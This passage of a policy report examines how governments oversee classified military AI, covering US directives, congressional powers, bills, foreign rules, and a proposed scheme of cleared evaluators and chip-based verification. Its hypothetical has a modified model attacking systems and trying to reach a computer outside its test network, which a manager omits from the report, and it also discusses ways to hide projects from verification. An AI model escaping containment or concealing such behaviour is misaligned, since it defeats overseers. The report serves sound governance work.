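| US rules for civilian agencies | No | Not on national security systems | Not on national security systems | White House budget office, and the public in part |
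| US memorandum of October 2024 (rescinded) | Voluntary tests only | Yes, except autonomous weapons | Yes, except autonomous weapons | Heads of agencies |
| US memorandum of June 2026 (NSPM-11) | No | Yes | Yes | Executive branch |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Only as part of a weapon | Only as part of a weapon | Senior defence officials; Congress sees waivers |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | No | Yes | Partly | Congress's defence committees |
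| S. 5601 (bill) | Yes, at large defence suppliers | Yes | No | Department of Defense; Congress for acute risks |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (bill) | No | Certain uses | Certain uses | Senior defence officials |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Not for purely military or security use | Not for purely military or security use | European Commission |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Partly | Not for defence | Not for defence; optional for national security | Member governments |
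| British defence AI policy | No | Yes | Yes | Ministry of Defence |
| China's rules on public generative AI | No | No | No | Chinese regulators |

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on the use of AI in defence and intelligence. A framework issued with it banned some uses and required extra precautions for others it called high-impact. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center report, found that most of the bans were narrow. The ban on using AI to infer a person's emotions, for instance, exempted agencies that had a "lawful and justified reason".

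High-impact uses included tracking people by their faces or other biometric markers for military action, and classifying someone as a terrorist. A few came closer to creating a dangerous capability, such as producing malicious software that could rewrite its own code or spread by itself. Agencies had to assess the effects of high-impact uses, test the systems and train the people who ran them.

But an agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver lasted a year, and the officer could renew it indefinitely. Agencies had to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses, but they did not have to give it to Congress. The staff who oversaw AI reported to the head of their own agency. Outsiders would probably not have known whether a secret project had followed every precaution or had them all waived.

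None of this is still in force. On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11, that replaced Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). Its main aim is to get AI into military and intelligence work faster. It also calls for systems in the field to be robust, steerable and controllable (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and it prohibits unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC thinks the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

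The details depend on a policy that the White House budget office and a committee on national security systems must write, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. "Controllable" could require a demanding test of whether a model stays within its limits, or only one line in a contract.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Anthropic had already lost its defence work over two limits it had set on Claude. Other labs may now be more reluctant to set their own limits.

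### What the weapons directive and civilian rules leave out

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets a person has chosen. It doesn't ban either kind. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it.

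The directive is unusual because it applies before anyone has built the weapon. But it doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so a program that chose and attacked computers on its own would need no review. A language model that only suggests targets to an officer wouldn't need one either.

Officials can also skip the review for "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define, or for systems that use non-lethal force against equipment. In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever been required to go through the review. Four years later it declined to say whether that had changed. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* reports that NSPM-11 orders the department to update the directive.

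The quality of a review depends on the tests behind it. Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of 268 major weapons systems and ended its contractor support. They also cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software recognised a tank only about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. Newer models probably do better, but the department needs testers to check.

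The department has also had trouble getting information from suppliers. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from start-ups, reviewed how companies had answered its questions on responsible AI. Some left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and the department had too few people and tools to check the answers.

The White House budget office sets separate rules for civilian agencies, which must test high-impact AI and publish inventories of how they use AI. Those rules exempt national security systems. The legal definition covers classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of troops, but not those used for routine work such as payroll. So the civilian rules can apply to a model when it is used to draft job adverts but not when the same model is used to read intercepted messages.

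### What Congress and the watchdogs can demand

American law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The two armed services committees oversee the military and write the annual defence act. All four can hold secret hearings and issue subpoenas, and Congress can refuse to pay for a programme. But the committees have to know what to ask about, and a training run may not look like an intelligence activity worth reporting.

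The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to tell Congress's defence committees when, for how long and why it waives Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The act also orders the department to set security standards for its AI suppliers, create a team to assess the models it uses, and set up a committee to study AGI.

The administration may not comply. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the administration has responded to parts of the 2026 act by rejecting Congress's authority to limit its power or by refusing to follow directions. Congress can respond by cutting funding, investigating or impeaching, but it can't force the department to write a report.

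Inspectors general work inside agencies and can demand almost any record. In 2022, the defence department's inspector general audited an Army contract with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion, and found that officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. A similar audit could cover a classified AI model. But the defence secretary can halt an audit to protect national security, though Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the department's and more than a dozen others.

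GAO, the audit office that reports to Congress, can demand records from most agencies and sue to get them. Its power is weakest for intelligence, because the president can stop it from suing over some records of foreign intelligence work.

Officials have also become harder for Congress to reach. In October 2025, Hegseth required most of the department's offices to get approval before communicating with Congress, though he exempted the inspector general (CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*). The White House has since told all agencies to get its approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

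### The November order on contractors

Congressional committees that can't get answers from an agency may turn to its suppliers. On 20 November 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House and the agency at once of any congressional request about their work for the executive branch. They must withhold communications that the government considers protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts and be barred from new ones, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026).

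The order covers tens of thousands of businesses (Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026)). It applies to every AI lab with a federal contract, though no account of it says that it singles out AI. If a committee asked OpenAI how its model behaved on a secret network, the White House would learn of the question before the committee got an answer.

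The White House says the order protects executive privilege from overreach by Congress, and accuses some congressional leaders of violating that privilege by harassing contractors. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful". The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that an instruction to withhold documents doesn't cancel a subpoena, so a company could face contempt proceedings if it obeys the White House and lose its contracts if it obeys Congress (Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026)). Courts may have to settle the conflict, and until they do, a lab that depends on defence work has a strong reason to disclose little.

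### Bills that would go further

S. 5601, which Republican senator Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September, would reach further into the labs than any other proposal. It would apply to companies with at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

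These companies would have to tell the department who can access their model weights, how they guard against insiders, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. They would have to report a serious incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding it material (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

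The defence secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of an acute national security risk. If a lab discovered on 1 March that someone had stolen its weights, the department would know by 4 March and Congress by 11 March. That would be a big improvement on waiting for a company to publish. But under the bill, the department would learn much more about its suppliers than Congress would learn about the department. The bill also would not cover a model that the government had trained without a large contractor.

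Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced in June, would restrict how the military uses AI for domestic surveillance, in fully autonomous weapons and in the use of nuclear weapons. It would also require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a named commander final authority over the use of force, require a new review when a weapon's AI changes significantly, and let staff report safety concerns anonymously (MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*). The review and reporting provisions would help with classified work, where a model can change after its first review and staff have few safe ways to object.

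The quickest way to pass new rules would be through the defence act for fiscal 2027. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the Senate version (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The House narrowly passed its own version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest over the war with Iran. Lau and colleagues report that in late November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the final bill. Those limits would do more to slow foreign programmes than to reveal anything about American ones.

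### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU had little scope to include these systems. A lab that sells the same model to banks and armies must still meet its duties under the Act for the civilian version. If an army's system later moves to civilian use, the Act applies from then on.

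The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a separate AI convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments may also exempt activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law, including human rights. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, and they probably would not have accepted a treaty that covered their secret programmes.

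The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 instruction on dependable AI covers the ministry's systems from early development to use, and makes senior people in each part of the ministry responsible for them. It is one of the few rules that apply to models the ministry trains, but no outside regulator enforces it. Parliament's Defence Committee can question ministers and officials but has no right to see classified material. The Intelligence and Security Committee does see classified material from the spy agencies, although ministers can withhold some of it and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports.

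China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they don't cover a company's internal models or the army's. China has told other governments that people should stay in control of weapons, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The army has published very little about how it tests its models, so outsiders can't tell whether its internal rules are stricter or looser than the American rules.

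### Talks on military AI

The international talks also focus on use. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. The declaration isn't binding, so the refusals mainly show how little the two leading AI powers were willing to promise.

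The UN General Assembly arranged informal discussions on military AI in Geneva during 2026. A separate UN group of experts has spent years on autonomous weapons and has a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a result. Even a strong agreement would cover only weapons that choose and attack targets, so it would not require a state to disclose that it had trained a model to find flaws in another country's power stations.

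### Where the rules stop

Suppose an American intelligence agency downloads an open-weight model and secretly trains it to shut down foreign power grids. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply, because the project is a cyber capability. California's law doesn't bind a federal agency, and S. 5601 would depend on a supplier, which this project doesn't have. The agency would have to tell the intelligence committees about a significant operation. But none of the statutes or bills described here would require it to report that its model had passed a capability threshold, or to let an independent tester examine the model first. NSPM-11's governance policy could add such a requirement, but it would last only as long as a president chose to keep it.

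Rules on use work well for rifles but less well for an AI model that a spy could copy, or that could attack real systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. With such a model, the damage might be done before the rules applied. There is still a reasonable case for regulating use, because a model usually harms nobody until it is used, and the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever software helped to plan them.

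In biology, at least, the Biological Weapons Convention bans development, even in secret programmes, but it has no inspectors. A model that designs a pathogen is itself neither a biological agent nor a weapon. An agency could describe the model as defensive research, as American officials described their copy of a Soviet bomblet, and the treaty's other members would have no way to check.

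## How could classified AI development be overseen?

Governments already let outsiders check some of their secret work. In the United States, engineers with security clearances inspect nuclear weapons plants, lawyers with clearances argue against the government in a secret court, and a president ordered independent review of classified research on people. All of these arrangements have had problems, and designers of AI oversight can learn at least as much from their failures as from their successes.

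### The nuclear weapons plants

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to check safety at the sites where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The board has five seats and had about 90 staff in 2019. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), it oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites and had ten inspectors working permanently at five of them.

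The board can't write rules, fine anyone or close a plant. But the law gives it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary, and the energy secretary must supply any report it demands. The secretary must also accept or reject each formal recommendation in writing, publish the reasons and send them to Congress.

This worked well for most of three decades. In one recent case, workers complained about the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The board investigated and in October 2025 identified 19 possible safety improvements.

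The board's access has been less secure in practice than in law. In May 2018 the department issued an order limiting that access, arguing that the old arrangements had blurred the line between a regulator and its adviser. GAO found that the order included restrictions not found in the law. Congress amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the board's rights, and the department replaced the order six months later.

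The second dispute has been worse. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the board fell to two members in January 2025, too few for a quorum, and to one in October. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, explained that after a year without a quorum the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. Those recommendations are its main way of forcing the secretary to answer in public.

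In March 2026, senior Energy Department officials issued new instructions on dealing with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board objected in an April letter that the instructions let the energy secretary decide what falls within the board's remit (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). By law, the secretary can refuse access only to someone who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. Some officials had also claimed they didn't have to answer certain requests while the board lacked a quorum.

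In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were the most serious in its history. The Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight of its requests in six months. The department had also excluded the board from a regular safety call among weapons sites and withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules. The board had been unable to review electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current. The department described some of the material as internal or outside the board's mission. This is the board's account, and the energy secretary had not replied to its April letter.

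### Secret research on people

In the 1940s, American government doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. An official at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in 1947 that documents about human experiments should stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. President Bill Clinton set up a committee in 1994 to investigate such experiments. It reported in October 1995 that the government could still do secret research on people, and it recommended special protections.

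Clinton adopted most of the recommendations in a March 1997 memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). Researchers would always have to get participants' consent and tell them that the project was classified. They would also have to name the agency paying for it, with a narrow exception for low-risk intelligence work. The head of the agency had to approve each project personally, and the White House had to publish a yearly count of projects and participants.

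The committee had wanted a panel made up entirely of outsiders with security clearances to review every project. Clinton required only one such outsider on each review board, but he gave every member a way to challenge a project without leaking anything. A single member who objected could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the director of the White House science office, who could block the project or hand the decision to a new panel of outsiders.

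The memorandum gave agencies a year to turn these protections into final rules, and barred them from doing classified human research after that without such rules. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*, recalled his promise that the committee's report would not be ignored. But three years later, a bill, the *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000*, still proposed to require review boards to approve classified research. The joint federal rule on human subjects, which agencies revised in 2017, has no section on classified work, though the Department of Defense put similar protections into its own instructions. The memorandum therefore seems to have had only a partial effect, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

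### Outside advisers in a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American agencies may conduct certain kinds of spying, and it usually hears only from the government. In 2015 Congress told the court to choose at least five outside advisers eligible for security clearances. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. The adviser can read secret material and argue against the government.

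In 2018, advisers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were too loose. The court refused to approve the rules as they stood, and the FBI had to change them.

Outside advisers can help only if someone appoints them. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications without hearing from an outsider. The applications had looked routine partly because the FBI left out facts that would have raised doubts. A classified AI programme could avoid scrutiny in the same way if its own managers decided which models were unusual enough to need a reviewer.

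### Deeks's remedies

Ashley Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI. She mainly means systems that can kill people or lead to their detention, though she also worries about cyber tools that could start a conflict. In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she proposes that the president personally approve the riskiest uses, after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. Presidents already have to approve covert action and notify Congress of it.

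The plan, as Patel describes it, would also have Congress ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint committee on AI. An independent expert board within the executive branch, with access to classified information, would review the programmes. The military would have to tell the public why it uses AI in its decisions and how it keeps those uses lawful.

Deeks doesn't expect legislators to understand a neural network, but if they regularly asked why a system had picked one target over another, officials would have a reason to buy systems that could explain their choices. Congress could also stop paying for a system until it became accurate enough. Deeks admits that a model may invent its explanations, so threatening to cut funding is probably more useful than asking for them. She expects little from the courts, but more from allies, who see some American secrets and could withhold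 cooperation, and from whistleblowers at the companies that build the models.

Most of these remedies begin only when an agency wants to use a system, so they would need to start earlier to cover training.

### A scheme for classified AI

Independent evaluators with security clearances would be the core of any oversight scheme. Deeks's expert board could employ them, and they could work permanently inside large programmes, as the nuclear board's inspectors do at weapons sites. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to accept embedded evaluators in their own labs. An agency's chief AI officer would be a poor substitute because the job involves promoting AI as well as checking it, as Patel points out.

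The programme would give the evaluators a safety case before training a model and again before using it. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Researchers at the institute GovAI proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, and nuclear plant operators have used similar documents for decades. The safety case before training would state what abilities the developers expected, how they would detect unexpected ones and how they would protect the model's weights. The one before use would cover who could use the model and how it could be shut down.

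A safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An evaluator therefore needs to test the AI model as well as read its safety case.

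A classified AI programme would have to notify legislators within a fixed time if a model crossed a capability threshold. Deeks bases such notices partly on the War Powers Resolution, which gives presidents 48 hours to report sending troops into hostilities. The Department of Defense already has 48 hours to tell Congress about certain cyber operations. An AI threshold would trigger the notice when the capability appeared, before anyone had used it.

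The threshold would have to be very precise. Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, split into three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit using the same driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The programs issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the programmers had to decide questions such as whether a few seconds of speeding counted. A threshold such as "can attack well-defended computers" leaves much more open to interpretation than a speed limit does. Evaluators and programme managers should agree on the targets, the number of attempts and the pass mark before the test.

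Accidents would need a separate reporting system. S. 5601, the Senate bill on AI suppliers, would make large companies report serious incidents to the Department of Defense. The oversight board could also remove the target and mission from each report and send the rest to every classified programme that used the same underlying model. Nuclear weapons sites already share safety lessons on a regular call. If even a shortened report would reveal too much, the board could tell only those programmes' evaluators about the accident.

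Staff would need someone with clearance, outside their chain of command, to hear their complaints. The sponsor of the HALO Act wants military staff to be able to report safety concerns anonymously, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting someone else argue a dissenter's case. Anonymity may be hard to preserve in a small team, so the right of appeal in Clinton's memorandum would also be useful.

Patel suggests publishing shortened, unclassified versions of agencies' inventories of high-impact AI, as the government has done with some of the surveillance court's opinions. If that revealed too much, an agency could instead publish a yearly count of its classified models, threshold crossings and serious incidents, much as Clinton wanted for research on human subjects.

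### One case from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a Department of Defense unit takes a commercial lab's model, removes its refusals and trains it on secret software flaws. The safety case assumes that the model will need expert help to attack well-defended systems. One Monday, in an evaluator's test, the model breaks into three such systems without help, which is above the agreed threshold. The deadlines below are invented, except for the 48-hour notice, which follows existing laws.

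| Time after the test | Who learns of it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The evaluator and the programme manager | Stop training and use, and lock down the weights |
| 24 hours | The defence secretary and the oversight board | The secretary can end the project; the board can demand any record |
| 48 hours | Selected members of the armed services and intelligence committees, with cleared technical staff | Question officials and hold a closed hearing |
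| 7 days | Evaluators in other programmes that use the same model | Test their own copies |
| 14 days | The president, who receives the board's opinion on a revised safety case | Approve more work, limit it or end it |
| End of the year | The public | See one more threshold crossing in the yearly count |

Suppose the model also tried to reach a computer outside the test network during the same test, and the manager leaves this out of the report. An engineer who noticed it goes to the board. The board asks for the logs and finds that the revised safety case is wrong about how well the network contains the model. It advises the president to keep the project stopped until the unit has rebuilt the network.

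The manager, the defence secretary and the president can each stop the work directly. The board can't, but the law would keep the project stopped until the president had received the board's opinion and answered it in writing. The president could still reject the advice. To end the project, Congress would then have to pass a law cutting off the money. If the president vetoed it, an override would need two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. That could take months, so the law that funds the programme should require the opinion and the written answer from the start.

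Without such a scheme, the unit's managers might be the only people who knew about the test result, and they might see it as a success.

### Finding another country's hidden project

A foreign government won't let American evaluators into its secret programmes, so other countries would have to look for signs of classified AI work from outside. AI chips are a good place to start because they are hard to make and a few companies dominate the supply chain. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Investigators could compare sales records with the chips in known data centres to look for any that are unaccounted for.

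Records of AI chips would have to be very accurate to reveal a classified project, because a frontier project might use 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, only about 0.6% of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Smuggling already makes these records unreliable, and a country that can make its own chips may not publish any.

Power use is harder to hide. At the power per chip of xAI's Colossus, 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts. Nearly all of that becomes heat, so the site also needs a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph substations, cooling units and construction work. But the images can't show what the chips are doing, and a secret project could rent part of an ordinary commercial data centre.

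Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit insiders, and sometimes an insider comes forward unasked. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed a large secret effort to enrich uranium, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel discovered a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, years after construction began. These are only the projects that were eventually found, so we can't tell from them how many stayed hidden.

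There is no solid estimate of the odds that one country would detect another's AI project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat how well countries can see one another's projects as an open question. They think visibility is probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI, so they have a strong interest in verification being possible.

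The chance of exposing a secret AI project depends on how many detection methods work against it. In an invented example, if chip records, power data, satellites, spies and whistleblowers each independently had a 20% chance of exposing a project in a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67%. If the project were hidden in a known data centre, making the first three methods useless, the chance would fall to 36%.

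A small project would be much harder to find. Adapting an existing model with 1,000 chips would take about 1.5 megawatts, which a military base or an ordinary data centre could easily supply. Outside methods are therefore much better at finding the largest training runs than at finding secret adaptations of existing models, which are the more likely kind of classified development. To find those adaptations, other countries would depend mostly on spies and insiders.

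Better security would make detection harder still. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This would work only if security were strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what was being built. A lab that reached RAND's highest security level would probably be safer from theft, but its rivals would know less about its work.

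### What chips could report

Chip makers could build some of the checks into the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware, machine learning and policy, describe four kinds of check. A chip could keep a secure record of how much computing it had done, perhaps with some facts about the data and training methods. Encrypted connections could show which chips were working together and limit how many. A chip could also provide proof of its location, or run only with a licence that had to be renewed.

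One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. If the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal could have made a longer round trip in that time. The owner doesn't have to reveal anything about the model.

If two governments agreed to tell each other about any model trained with more than 10^27 operations, their chips could report the total operations for each training run without revealing the weights, data or purpose. An inspector could then confirm that the reported runs stayed below the limit and that the chips in a registered data centre had not moved. O'Gara and colleagues think auditors might also be able to test a model without seeing its weights, which would help with overseeing classified models.

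But the chips could not track computing on unregistered hardware, including millions of chips already sold. A low compute total also would not show that a model was harmless, since further training to improve its hacking might use very little compute. A state could also take a chip apart and try to forge its reports. O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against such tampering essential, but it remains an unsolved research problem. Governments would also worry that the reporting system might leak secrets, especially if a rival had helped design it.

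Chip-based checks are therefore more promising for verifying an agreement on large training runs than for finding secret military versions of existing models. They would also take years to spread, because chipmakers would have to design new chips and data centres would have to replace their old ones.

### Leaks, delay and refusal

At the invented rate of 0.1% per person used earlier, twenty evaluators would add about two percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak. A programme could reduce the damage by having evaluators test the model on the programme's computers, so that none of them held a copy of the weights. Leaks also do not seem to have been a regular problem at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board says the Department of Energy and its contractors gave board staff access "without hesitation" for decades, which they would hardly have done if staff had regularly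 leaked information.

Oversight also takes time. In the example above, the project stops for at least two weeks, and fixing the network could take much longer. That may be acceptable in peacetime, since OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in 2026 and kept its lead in several areas. During an attack, the president could approve an urgent defensive use at once and report it to Congress within 48 hours. Officials might then call everything urgent, but the board could discourage this by publishing how often they used the exception.

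Overseers may come to share the views of the people they inspect, particularly if they work beside them for years or hope to join their organisation. Moving evaluators between programmes and barring them from working for a supplier soon after they leave would help. Neither measure would stop a president from weakening an oversight board. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that a 2019 law prevents most of the board's members from staying on after their terms end. Presidents can therefore empty the board by not filling its seats. Congress could let members stay until they are replaced and write the staff's powers into law, so that inspections continue without a quorum.

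Members of Deeks's expert board could still lose their jobs. Patel says the board might follow the model of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 Trump removed that board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

The hardest problem is an executive that refuses access. The nuclear board had a clear legal right to information, a written agreement with the department and a duty to report refusals to Congress, but it still could not get into some meetings. A better law would cut off the programme's funding unless the board certified every six months that it had received the access it needed. American officials can face criminal charges for spending money that Congress has not provided. The administration might still find a way around the condition, but it would have to break a spending law instead of just ignoring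 a request. The board could also abuse this power by demanding too much, so a court with security clearance would need to settle disputes quickly.

Rival governments may accept no limits. In the podcast, Rozenshtein asks Deeks whether Congress would restrain military AI while both parties want to beat China. She concedes that it might not if China were pulling ahead. But she argues that American soldiers don't want systems that might turn on them, and that allies may prefer to buy well-tested ones.

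Much of the scheme would be worth having whatever China did. Finding a flaw in its own model, or catching an insider copying the weights, makes a government safer without helping a rival. Long pauses are harder to defend when a rival is close behind, but a president who decided not to pause could still keep the evaluators, the incident reports and the notices to Congress.
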